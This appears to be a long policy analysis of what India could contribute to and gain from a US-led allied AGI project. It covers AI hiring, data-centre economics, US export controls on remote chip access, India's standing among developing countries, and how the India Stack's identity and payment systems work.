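Recruitment of AI engineers in India grew by 59.5 per cent in the year to April 2026, the fastest rate in the world, according to LinkedIn figures reported in LatestLY's *Hiring Surge in India*. Hiring of all kinds in India is 40 per cent above its pre-pandemic level, according to LinkedIn data published by the World Economic Forum (2026). Pay is less encouraging. In a survey of 2,541 Indian employees described by People Matters, more than half of those in AI-exposed jobs reported flat or lower earnings over the past year, even though most employers said they paid extra for AI skills.

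All of this hiring reflects demand from companies that want to use AI, and is little evidence of what a laboratory needs to build it. At an event described in the Atlantic Council's *How India's AI talent playbook can provide a blueprint*, the American technology analyst Martijn Rasser put the world's elite researchers and machine-learning engineers at around ten thousand, mostly in the United States and China. He saw applied work as the opportunity for emerging powers. Indian engineers could therefore be very useful to an allied project once it had a model to deploy in hospitals, banks and government offices.

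If the project built AGI that met Forethought's definition, that AGI would undercut Indian workers too, and the workforce India had offered as its contribution would lose most of its value. Millions of Indian jobs would be at risk at the same time, which gives India good reason to bargain for a share of the project's income rather than for engineering contracts.

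## What do India's market and data centres add?

India would offer an allied AGI project sites for data centres and a very large market that so far brings in little money. American companies would own most of the chips in those data centres and control the models running on them. These companies already have access to the market and the sites without India being a member of any project. India's bargaining power comes from the land, electricity and legal permission the companies need.

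### Many users, little income

OpenAI (2026) counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India in February. Sensor Tower, an outside firm that estimates app use, found that Indians had downloaded ChatGPT more than 300 million times by early 2026. It also estimated that ChatGPT had 180 million monthly users in India in January, according to AIChief, a technology site. The weekly and monthly figures are compatible because the monthly count includes people who don't use ChatGPT every week.

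Indian users of generative AI apps bring in very little revenue. Indians made 16 per cent of the world's 3.8 billion downloads of these apps in 2025, up from 10 per cent in 2023, but less than 1 per cent of in-app purchases by value, according to Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). The average Indian download therefore earned less than a sixteenth of the world average. Powered by AI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* gives shares of about 20 per cent and 1 per cent, which would put the figure at about a twentieth.

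In-app purchase figures exclude advertising, web subscriptions and business contracts, so the real gap could be smaller. AI companies were also giving their products away. Perplexity, an AI search company, offered its paid service free to customers of the Indian mobile operator Airtel until January 2026, and OpenAI did the same for Indian users with ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription. Both offers have ended, so it should soon be clearer how many Indians will pay. Indians also use chatbots less than Americans, who spent about 21 per cent more time a week on the leading apps in 2025.

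An analyst quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* argued that AI companies would gain "hundreds of millions" of customers if only 10 or 20 per cent of India's digital users subscribed. That figure is too high. Based on a count of 830 million internet users, it would be 83 to 166 million. If each paid $5 a month, they would bring in roughly $5 billion to $10 billion a year, which is a good business but small compared with Belfield's estimate of what frontier training will cost.

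India's users also generate data in many languages, including the 22 listed in the constitution, most of which have far less text on the web than English does. Conversations, corrections and voice recordings in Tamil or Bengali could help a model serve people who speak those languages. Bordoloi, writing on the website of Sify, an Indian data-centre operator, describes India as a huge place to gather data and to refine and test models. That description is closer to marketing than to measurement, and no well-known study shows that such data would make a frontier model more capable in general. The data would more likely improve products for Indians, and American companies can already collect much of it from their own users.

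### The data-centre boom

Investors committed more than $300 billion to Indian AI data centres within a year, according to *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium expects operating capacity to at least triple in three years, while more optimistic forecasts are for sixfold growth. Microsoft has announced investments of $17.5 billion over four years and Amazon $8.3 billion by 2030, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India's Data Center Boom Shifts Into a Capital-Intensive Phase*. Google plans a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with the Indian companies Adani and Airtel.

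These are commitments rather than money spent, and India is starting from a small base. EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026) cites government figures of about 1,575 megawatts of installed capacity. Tripling that would give 4.7 gigawatts, slightly less than the 5 gigawatts Belfield projected for a single frontier training run in 2030. Much of India's capacity also serves ordinary cloud customers and is spread over many sites, whereas a training run needs its chips closely linked. India's data centres therefore look better suited to inference (running finished models for users).

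Tax is a large part of the attraction. The Indian budget for 2026–27 proposed a tax holiday until March 2047 for foreign companies that serve cloud customers worldwide from Indian data centres. The foreign company buys data-centre services from an approved Indian operator, and India does not tax its income from customers abroad. It must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which keeps those sales within the tax system, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Indian cloud companies do not qualify, according to India Briefing's *Budget 2026 Explainer*, so the scheme favours their foreign competitors in the export market.

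Rhodium ranks Mumbai as the second-cheapest major data-centre hub in the world to build in, after Shanghai. India's wholesale electricity prices fell by 16 per cent in 2025, partly because the country added a record 50 gigawatts of renewable capacity.

The weak point is demand at home. Rhodium Group finds that Indian customers leave much of the country's existing compute unused, even at subsidised rates. Most Indian businesses have little use for AI chips yet. Indian researchers still face a shortage, because a laboratory training a large model needs far more chips than the public pool can spare. Rhodium concludes that the new centres will mainly serve customers abroad.

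Data centres in India will be slow to build because land is hard to acquire and a typical project may need 30 to 40 separate approvals. Factories and data centres also pay much more for electricity than the low wholesale price, because they pay surcharges that subsidise other customers, as well as duties and transmission charges.

India's grid cannot always deliver the power the country generates. In the second quarter of 2026, grid limits forced India to discard more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar output, or 11 per cent of the total. Averaged over the quarter, that is about 3.7 gigawatts, more than twice the installed capacity of all the country's data centres. But the surplus comes in daylight and often in the wrong place, while data centres run all night. To run on it, they would need new transmission lines and either batteries or other power stations, which would reduce India's cost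 advantage.

### What a host controls

If an American company ran a frontier model at a data centre in Visakhapatnam, the site would be subject to Indian courts, and the Indian government could tax it, inspect it, cut off its electricity or seize the servers. But the company could keep the model weights encrypted and hold the keys in the United States. If the encryption held, seizing the servers would give India the chips but not the model. India would also struggle to get replacement chips, because the US government controls their export.

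The company could switch off the Indian service remotely and send its other customers' requests to data centres elsewhere. India could therefore harm a project but could not easily take over what the project had built. The amount of harm would depend on how much of the project's compute was in India. Losing 2 per cent would be a nuisance, while losing 20 per cent could leave many customers without service.

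Bargaining power also shifts towards the host country once a data centre is built. A company can seek competing offers from several countries before construction, but it cannot move the finished building, so the host can then demand better terms. Political economists call this the obsolescing bargain. The effect is weaker for AI data centres because their chips go out of date within a few years, and each time the company replaces them it can put the new ones in another country.

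Hosting data centres would not by itself give India sovereign AI, meaning models and compute that a state can keep using without another state's permission. OpenAI describes its partnership with India's Tata Group as building "sovereign AI capabilities". Data centres in India would help keep Indian users' data in the country, but if OpenAI kept control of the models, India would still depend on an American company and the US government, which regulates it.

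Hosting foreign compute would make it harder for India to break with Washington, but would not oblige it to take America's side against China. Rhodium overstates the case when it argues that a country which hosts foreign compute and sells foreign models cannot be neutral, even though it notes that Chinese models appeal to Indian developers. Its more careful claim is that India's alignment will depend partly on what Washington offers. New Delhi will want reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a strategic role in allied production.

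### Indian IT companies as a route to customers

Rhodium sees India's IT services industry as a strategic route for American AI to reach businesses worldwide. A bank that wants to use a frontier model has to connect it to old databases, decide which records it may read, test its answers and train staff. Indian companies such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys already run computer systems for many large foreign businesses, so they often know the software and have the client's trust. They can also place engineers inside a client's organisation for less than American competitors would charge. Rhodium thinks they could reach developing countries where American companies have little presence.

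This would help an AGI project that needed income or wanted its models to spread before China's did. But the evidence is still mostly partnerships and plans, and there is little public data on how much American AI these companies have sold abroad. OpenAI's agreement with Tata, which includes speeding up adoption by businesses, is an ordinary commercial deal that didn't require a joint project.

Indian IT companies would not install only American models. They are paid to make a system work, and a client that wants a cheap Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can hire the same engineers to install it. If the United States wanted Indian companies to favour American models, it would have to offer better prices or more dependable access. Coding agents also threaten this business, as they do Indian software work in general.

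### Could Chinese developers rent the spare compute?

Operators of empty data centres in India would have reason to rent to Chinese AI developers, who need chips. Rhodium warned in October 2026 that Chinese companies would want to rent India's excess compute for as long as American export controls allowed remote access. Renting avoids a ban on buying because the chips never enter China. The customer sends its data and code over the internet, trains a model on the remote machines and downloads the weights.

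Chinese companies have reportedly done this elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* cites a Financial Times report that the two companies leased data centres in Singapore and Malaysia from non-Chinese operators. There is no well-known public case of a leading Chinese developer doing the same in India.

The US government closed much of this gap three weeks after Rhodium's report. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. A centre also needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers.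 Centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is roughly the output of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large order between its sites. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected operators or rent through a company whose ownership is hard to trace.

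The rule gives India good reason to police its operators. It lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a high risk of diversion and requires licences for most chip exports to them. India is not on the list, but the Commerce Department can add countries, and those that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls. India is also warier of Chinese technology than most possible hosts, having banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020.

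Smugglers have already moved restricted Nvidia chips through India. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, identified 50 shipments of these chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would be about 440 chips at the average price in Chinese university purchases that C4ADS also traced. That is a small number for three countries, but it covers only the shipments that C4ADS found.

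### Opposition in the states

Indian states compete for data centres with subsidies. Rhodium Group expects the main political risk to investors to come from the states, and considers the national tax holiday comparatively secure. The states justified their subsidies by promising jobs, but data centres cannot provide many once construction ends.

*Why Aren't the Data Centres Paying Us?* (Chavaly, 2026) lists some of the incentives offered to data centres, including land at 25 to 50 per cent off and a subsidy of one rupee per unit of electricity for 20 years. A one-gigawatt centre running constantly would receive about 8.8 billion rupees a year, or roughly $100 million, from the electricity subsidy alone. According to official documents, the Google and Adani project at Visakhapatnam is expected to have 1,725 permanent jobs once it is operating. If a one-gigawatt centre employed that many people,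 the subsidy would come to about 5 million rupees per job each year. Chavaly, a former civil servant, doubts the official number, citing industry data that a very large centre may need only 30 to 60 permanent staff on site.

Concerns about water and land add to the resentment. The Visakhapatnam site is 860 metres from a wildlife sanctuary, and environmental activists have gone to court. Opposition is likely to grow if residents see scarce water and subsidised power going to computers that mostly serve foreigners. The national government could respond by requiring more data to stay in India, which would raise domestic demand for the centres but could annoy the US government.

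To settle these disputes, an allied project would have to negotiate with state governments as well as New Delhi. The states control much of the land and water that data centres need, and they influence what the centres pay for electricity. A new state government could refuse further subsidies or delay permits for an expansion, even if New Delhi had promised to host the project on stable terms.

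## Would India bring other developing countries with it?

India can get developing countries to attend its meetings and sign its declarations, but there is little evidence that their governments change their policies when India does. When China founded its own AI organisation in July 2026, most of India's BRICS partners joined but India did not. India could probably help an allied AGI project more by adapting AI models for poorer countries than by making the project look respectable to them.

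The argument for including India is that non-members would object less to a US-led project if India belonged to it. This matters less for Belfield's partnership, which could train its models without any developing country's consent. Forethought's plan calls for outsiders to stop training frontier models, and O'Keefe's pact is open to most states that want to join, so both would gain if India made other governments more willing to cooperate.

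Supporting the claim would require cases in which India took a position and other governments then moved towards it. High attendance at a summit in New Delhi is weaker evidence, because a government can attend and sign a statement without changing its policies.

### India's record as a convenor

In January 2023, early in its year chairing the G20 group of large economies, India held an online "Voice of Global South" summit for more than 100 countries. It did not invite China or other G20 members, according to Deccan Herald. India held a second summit that November and a third in August 2024. In *Global South's Peregrination Excogitating India as Its Compass*, Sharma takes the turnout at the first two as a sign of trust in India, but joining a video call takes a government almost no effort.

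India also used its G20 year as a publicity campaign. CSIS's *India's Future Strategic Choices* cites a count of almost 1,000 signs and banners along the 12 kilometres between Delhi's airport and President Biden's hotel. India's G20 coordinator called this "branding". The year also produced the most concrete thing India has recently obtained for other developing countries, when the G20 admitted the African Union as a permanent member in September 2023 on Modi's proposal. However, Biden had endorsed the idea in December 2022 and China also supported it, so India had little resistance to overcome.

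The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a closer parallel to an allied AGI project, because it began as a group of mostly rich democracies that included India. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists fifteen founding members in 2020, of which only India and Mexico were developing countries. India chaired GPAI in 2024, the same year GPAI partnered with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. GPAI's members now include 46 countries and the European Union.

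Most poorer countries are still outside GPAI. Okolo and Raji (2026) observe in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that GPAI's principles and similar frameworks are gaining momentum without them. India is not wholly to blame, since GPAI required new members to accept principles that the OECD had written. Still, India's membership did not make GPAI attractive to the developing world, and two of the developing countries that did join, Brazil and Senegal, have since also joined China's organisation.

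### The 2026 AI Impact Summit

India's largest effort was the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, the first of the global AI summits held in a developing country. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), by South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, puts attendance at more than half a million people. By the end of the summit, 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). South Centre counted 92 signatories by March. The previous summit's declaration, in Paris, had 61, according to The Week (2026). The United States refused to sign in Paris, but Fortune (2026) reports that both it and China endorsed the Delhi text.

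The declaration is nonbinding, so governments could sign it easily. Its seven themes include energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources, and it refers to several voluntary schemes. One, the Global AI Impact Commons, is meant to help countries copy each other's successful uses of AI. Another would collect tools and benchmarks for making AI trustworthy. Separately, AI companies voluntarily committed to improve understanding of how people use AI and to test their models better across languages and cultures. They are to report progress through an existing voluntary framework.

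No well-known public record shows what these schemes have produced since. South Centre's May assessment calls the declaration's language "aspirational" and treats implementation as still to come. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to provide developing countries with computing power, data and skills, which gives some idea of what practical help would cost.

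The summit shows that Indian diplomats can write a text that neither the US nor China objects to. That skill would be useful in negotiating safety rules. But the summit is poor evidence that other countries follow India, because none of them had to give anything up to sign.

### Do other governments follow India?

China's new AI body is a better test of whether India would bring other developing countries with it. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). It had 38 founding members by November, according to Cao and Sun's *Foreign Ministry welcomes more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), published by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils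 WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of them, including 13 African states and seven of the eleven BRICS members: China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran. India is absent, and an opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week, *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), warned that staying out could isolate the country.

If these governments took their lead from New Delhi, some of them would probably have waited. This test is limited, because India is not known to have campaigned against WAICO and joining may require as little of them as signing the Delhi declaration did. China's most specific pledge is 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), an average of only 1,000 a year.

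Pakistan is the only South Asian country on the list, but the others probably didn't stay off it out of deference to India. The Maldives made India withdraw its troops in 2024, and many Bangladeshis resent India for sheltering Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister whom protesters drove out that August. Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka may have seen little to gain from WAICO yet.

India also has rivals as a spokesman for developing countries. When it hosted the BRICS summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping offered members an open-source AI zone, a cloud platform and an alliance for training engineers, according to *Before Trump Meets Xi, Look at What China Just Gave BRICS* (2026). Eric Olander, editor of the website China Global South Project, told Deccan Herald in 2023 that Beijing saw India as a major rival in Asia, "but not in terms of global south leadership". Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024 and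 BRICS in 2025, when BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance. It can talk to both Washington and Beijing without India's help.

Votes in the UN General Assembly give some support to the idea that other developing countries would follow India. A study by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, finds that coalitions of developing countries commonly shared India's position from 1946 to 2015. However, agreement doesn't show who was leading, and most developing countries voted differently from India on two prominent recent resolutions. In March 2022, 141 states condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine while India abstained. In October 2023, India abstained again when about 120 states called for a truce in Gaza.

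Sudha Ramachandran argued in The Diplomat that India's abstention in the Gaza vote undermined its claim to lead the Global South. An analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post replied that India's leadership had never depended on that one issue, because the Global South is "an extremely diverse set of nations". The reply is fair, but the same diversity means that India could not bring these countries into the project as a bloc.

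No well-known survey has measured whether people or officials in developing countries would trust a US-led AI project more if India belonged to it.

### Chinese open-weight models in poorer countries

The choices of software developers may matter more than those of foreign ministries. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a developer in Kampala can train one further on local languages and run it without paying for each use. Most of the leading American models run on the servers of their makers, who charge for access and decide how far customers can modify the models.

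*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga 2026) reports that developers have made more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Google's models come second, with 83,000. These figures are global, so they do not measure use in poorer countries, but Munga finds the same preference among many African developers.

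Beijing has built its diplomacy around this advantage. The Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on 17 July, the day Xi opened the Shanghai AI conference and promised to provide AI as an "international public good". *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that many analysts see WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica.

Yet Munga warns against reading the use of Chinese models as a political choice. The developer of Sunflower, a Ugandan language model, built it on the Chinese model Qwen 3 but turned to Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train, need less compute to run, fit on phones and handle speech, which helps where many people cannot read. Google won this developer over with a suitable product and did not need India's endorsement.

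India could help make more such products. *Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker, 2026) proposes a "corridor" for distilling and spreading AI models as part of TRUST, the current US–India technology initiative. Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. For example, an American laboratory could let Indian engineers collect a few million answers about farming, health and schoolwork from its best model, and use them to train a model small enough for a cheap phone. If India then published the weights, a clinic in Zambia could keep using the model even if US policy changed.

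Publishing model weights would address a fear that American diplomacy cannot easily remove. *Open or closed AI* (Jaipragas, 2026) argues that smaller states should not pick a side early, because both the United States and China have indicated that they would shut other countries out of frontier models. An American promise not to do so would last only if the next president kept it. Countries could use published weights without relying on such a promise, and Indian engineers could adapt the weights more cheaply than American engineers could. India also has experience with users who are poor, speak many languages and often prefer talking to typing, and it already exports digital identity and payment systems to other developing countries.

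The plan has several weaknesses. Data in Tamil or Bengali does not teach a model Hausa, so India would still need African partners to collect recordings and check answers. An AGI project would also want to keep its strongest abilities secret. That would limit India to distilling older or weaker models, which would have to compete with China's latest. India could also carry out the plan without joining the project, because a licence from one American company would be enough.

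India also can't be relied on to promote American models. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, Dhanani (2026) describes India as an AI supplier to the Global South in its own right, alongside China and the Gulf states, and considers this a challenge to American leadership. Some Indians want to use Chinese models at home. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an Indian opinion article, argues that a Chinese open-weight model running on Indian hardware might leave India more sovereign than an American model that processes every query under US jurisdiction. If the Indian government accepted that argument, it would be hard for it to urge countries such as Kenya to reject Chinese models.

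### Would joining destroy what makes India useful?

India can speak to both camps because other governments believe it makes its own decisions. If it joined a US-led AGI project, they might see it as Washington's representative, and it would then lose the reputation for which the project had recruited it. Zhang, in *India's Strengthening of Relations with the "Global South"*, argues that developing countries are already suspicious of India's growing ties with the West and fear friction with China if they follow India. Zhang teaches at a Chinese university and China competes with India for the same role, so the paper is better evidence of how Chinese scholars see India than of what African governments think.

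Events in 2026 suggest that India can belong to a loose US-led group and still bring other countries together. India joined Pax Silica in the same month that it hosted the AI Impact Summit. China still signed the summit's declaration, and Xi Jinping came to New Delhi for the BRICS summit in September.

An AGI project would be a harder case because it would deny other countries a technology they may want. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Forethought's proposed limit on frontier training outside the project would create a similar division between members and non-members. As a member, India would be defending the kind of division it has opposed for half a century, and China would surely point this out.

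India's conduct may affect its standing more than its memberships do. An article in The Wire, an Indian news site, criticises the government for presenting silence on world crises as strategic autonomy, when India's older tradition was to join the argument "loudly and forthrightly". On this view, India could keep its reputation as a member of a US-led project if it criticised the project openly, and could lose it through silence even if it never joined.

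It is doubtful that poorer states want India to represent them in the project. They have no voice in it now, and the usual reply to the objection is that India's membership would give them one. But Okolo and Raji describe how the African Union and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian group, have written their own AI strategies. The African strategy gives weight to electronic waste, data centres' water use and the loss of African knowledge and culture. A junior member could raise such concerns but would have no vote.

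India's interests also differ from those of smaller countries. India could receive 0.9 per cent of the equity under Forethought's plan, but only if shares are distributed by population. If 190 countries split the same 5 per cent equally, each would get about 0.026 per cent, which would more than double Senegal's share and eliminate almost all of India's. If India negotiated for smaller countries as well as itself, it would have to choose which method of distribution to support.

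The African Union's admission to the G20 suggests a better method. India used its position as chair to get African states a seat of their own, and it could similarly make its entry to an AGI project conditional on guaranteed access for poorer countries. India would have to insist on this before joining, while Washington still wanted its consent, and doing so would use bargaining power that it may want for its own demands.

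## How does the India Stack work, and is it a rival model of governing technology?

The India Stack is India's set of shared digital systems for proving identity, making payments and exchanging records. The government or a non-profit body runs the core of most of these systems, and private companies compete to offer services that use them. This approach, known as digital public infrastructure (DPI), is a real alternative to leaving identity and payments to large technology companies, but not a model for building AGI, which needs far more money and secrecy than a payment network. The India Stack could still help an allied AGI project distribute its benefits.

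### One loan and one payment

Suppose a shopkeeper in Lucknow applies for a loan of 100,000 rupees (about $1,040) through a lender's phone app. The lender must first confirm the shopkeeper's identity. It uses Aadhaar, a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government body, issues after recording a person's fingerprints, irises and face. The shopkeeper enters the number, then a one-time code sent by text message. UIDAI checks the code and sends the lender the shopkeeper's name, address, date of birth and photograph. This electronic know-your-customer check replaces photocopies and a visit to a branch.

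The lender may also want a document such as a driving licence. DigiLocker, an online document wallet, fetches it from the department that issued it, so the lender doesn't have to check for forgery.

The lender next needs the shopkeeper's bank statements. Applicants used to upload these themselves, and Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) notes that some ways of sharing them exposed people's login details. Now the lender can request them through an account aggregator, a company licensed by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, to carry financial records between institutions. If the shopkeeper approves the request, the bank encrypts the statements and the aggregator passes them on. The lender then makes its own decision and, if it approves the loan, transfers the money.

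A customer can pay a shop through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) by scanning the shop's code with an app such as PhonePe and entering a PIN. The app's sponsoring bank passes the instruction to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a bank-owned non-profit company. NPCI then tells the customer's bank to take the money from the customer's account and the shop's bank to add it to the shop's account. This usually takes seconds.

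| Step | Who runs it | Who sees the data | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (Aadhaar) | UIDAI | The lender; UIDAI also records which organisation asked | The lender, usually a few rupees |
| Documents (DigiLocker) | The IT ministry | The lender | Taxpayers |
| Bank statements (account aggregator) | 17 registered companies | The lender; the aggregator carries the data but cannot read it | The lender |
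| Payment (UPI) | NPCI | Both banks, NPCI and the apps | Mostly banks and payment companies |

The lender's fee for bank statements is new. Business Standard's *Account aggregator network gets a rate card; tech middlemen cut out* (2026) describes a standard price list, due to start on 1 November 2026, that splits the fee between the bank holding the data, the aggregator and Sahamati, the network's self-regulatory body. Banks previously got nothing for supplying the data. They will earn a fee only if enough of their transfers succeed each month, with the threshold starting at 80 per cent in December. Nobody in the network may charge customers directly for sharing data, though a lender could recover the cost through its interest rate.

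Consent is the weak point of this design, because a borrower who needs money can hardly refuse. One approval can also cover many transfers. According to Prokerala's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26* (2026), the network had recorded more than 450 million consents and 5 billion data transfers by June 2026, or about 11 transfers per consent. Many of these transfers may be harmless, since nearly 60 million people use the network to track their own finances.

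### Scale and cost

UPI handled 24.72 billion transactions in November 2026, worth 31.13 trillion rupees or about $325 billion, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). In the first half of the year it carried 86.7 per cent of India's payments by number but only 9.6 per cent by value, according to RBI data in Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). The average UPI payment was 1,297 rupees, down from 1,848 in 2021, which suggests people increasingly use UPI for everyday shopping. Aadhaar handles about 100 million identity checks a day, and UIDAI is preparing for up to 300 million.

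Running UPI costs about 200 billion rupees ($2.1 billion) a year, according to industry estimates in Mondal (2026), *The art and science behind UPI transaction fee*. That is about three-quarters of a rupee per payment, or less than one US cent. But merchants have paid nothing since January 2020, and a parliamentary committee found that the government's subsidy covers only about 11 per cent of the industry's costs. Banks and payment companies bear most of the rest. The committee warned that this could hold back investment in security and in smaller towns.

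In September 2026 NPCI announced a fee of 0.4 per cent, capped at 300 rupees, on most payments to merchants above 2,000 rupees. The customer's bank would get 40 per cent of the fee, the payment gateway 30 per cent, the app 20 per cent and the app's sponsoring bank 10 per cent. The opposition called the fee a tax, and traders lobbied the finance minister. Two days before the start date, NPCI postponed the fee until after Diwali, according to The Hitavada's *MDR on UPI transactions deferred No new date announced* (2026). In December Business Today's *MDR on UPI likely to come into effect after UP elections?* (2026) predicted a further delay, until after five state elections due before March.

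The fee also faces a challenge in the Supreme Court, which has declined to suspend it in the meantime. NPCI argues that merchants may not pass the charge on to customers and that it affects only about 0.4 per cent of payments to merchants, according to The New Indian Express' *NPCI defends UPI MDR in SC* (2026). The government had earlier said the fee affected just under 4 per cent of all UPI transactions and 20 per cent of their value, which is hard to reconcile with NPCI's figure. Public control has kept UPI cheap for users but has also made it politically difficult to charge enough to maintain the system.

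Account aggregators are smaller but growing. Sahamati estimates that they supported 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees ($40 billion) in the year to March 2026, or 8.4 per cent of lending to individuals and small businesses by value (IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026)). Customers have often had to register with several aggregators (Business Today's *RBI’s Account Aggregator interoperability reform* (2026)). The RBI plans to let aggregators work with one another from the end of December (The New Indian Express's *RBI allows account aggregator interoperability* (2026)).

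### Has it helped poorer Indians?

The share of Indian adults with a financial account rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to 78 per cent in 2021, according to World Bank surveys. Aadhaar made it easier to open an account, but much of the increase was also due to a government campaign that offered free basic accounts from 2014. About a third of account holders in 2021 had not used their account in the past year. Published estimates of the savings from electronic identity checks range from a few cents to more than $20 per customer, so they are a poor basis for claims about the total benefit.

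The best evidence on welfare comes from two large randomised trials by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar. In Andhra Pradesh they studied biometric smartcards that were separate from Aadhaar. People collected their wages and pensions faster, and officials stole less of the money. The state kept paying people who had no card.

Jharkhand was stricter and required Aadhaar checks for subsidised food. The trial covered shops serving about 15 million people. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about a tenth of their benefits. When the state later used the records to cut supplies to shops, theft fell sharply, but so did the amount of food households received. Biometric identity can therefore reduce corruption, but poor people may lose benefits unless officials provide another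 way to collect them.

There is also good evidence that UPI widened access to credit. Shashwat Alok and colleagues compared areas where banks joined UPI early with areas where they joined late. Lending to first-time and riskier borrowers grew more where banks joined early, apparently without a rise in defaults. A likely reason is that digital payments leave a record lenders can examine.

Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who set up Aadhaar, makes a similar case for account aggregators. Webindia123's *Nilekani calls for wider use of financial data* (2026) reports his argument that they can help gig workers and very small businesses borrow. In Sahamati's data, first-time borrowers took out 18.2 per cent of the loans and women 19.8 per cent. These figures don't show how many of these borrowers would have got a loan anyway.

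### Public core, private services

India builds or sponsors a shared system first and then invites companies to compete on it. In the United States, a private company usually owns the network and sets its terms. Visa and Mastercard decide the rules and many of the fees for card payments, and Apple and Google control the app stores. The European Union generally leaves such systems in private hands but regulates access to them, for example by making banks share account data with licensed competitors when a customer agrees. China let Alipay and WeChat Pay build huge private payment systems, then in 2018 made them route payments through a central clearing house.

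These differences are matters of degree. The US Federal Reserve launched its own instant-payment service, FedNow, in 2023, though American banks don't have to join. India's systems are also less open than the phrase "open standards" suggests. UIDAI runs a closed central database, and NPCI decides which apps may connect to UPI. Aadhaar spread quickly partly because the state required it for welfare and taxes.

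A public core has not prevented private companies from dominating the services either. PhonePe, which the American retailer Walmart controls, handled 45.1 per cent of UPI transactions in October 2026 and Google Pay handled 31.9 per cent, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026). In 2020 NPCI announced a limit of 30 per cent for any one app. It has postponed the deadline for complying twice and will probably postpone it again this month. An app over the limit would have to stop accepting new users, which would annoy the public.

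PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, replies that 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI, so rivals can still recruit many new users. His co-founder adds that users can easily switch apps. The fall in the two companies' combined share, from 85.1 per cent two years ago, gives this argument some support. But if PhonePe failed on a busy day, nearly half of all UPI payments would need another route at once. Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026) reports that Randeep Surjewala, an opposition politician, objects to foreign ownership and wants the dominant foreign companies to pay $50 million to $100 million a year to use the system.

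India has therefore accepted American control of the most popular payment apps while keeping control of the core system and its rules. In an allied AGI project, the United States would instead control the core model, and Indian companies would build services on it.

### Exclusion, surveillance and leaks

In 2018, UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that about 12 per cent of Aadhaar checks for government services failed. Worn fingerprints and poor connections are common causes. Many people succeed on another attempt, so a failed check does not always mean a lost benefit. But at the present volume, even a 1 per cent failure rate would mean a million failures a day. Officials reply that departments must accept other proof and may not refuse benefits because a check fails. The Jharkhand results suggest that this protection depends on local officials who may not apply it.

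Privacy campaigners fear that a single number makes it easy to link records from different parts of a person's life. UIDAI responds that it doesn't collect the purpose of a check, and that its new app lets people lock their biometrics and see who has checked their identity. The app also makes checks more common. The Pioneer's *Aadhaar App crosses 3.1 crore downloads in 5 months of launch* (2026) lists hotel check-ins, hospital admissions and event entry among its uses. By August more than 200 organisations had signed up for these offline checks, according to Free Press Journal's *Aadhaar App Crosses 5 Crore Downloads* (2026). Hotel guests may be legally free to show another document, but that right is of little use if the clerk insists on Aadhaar.

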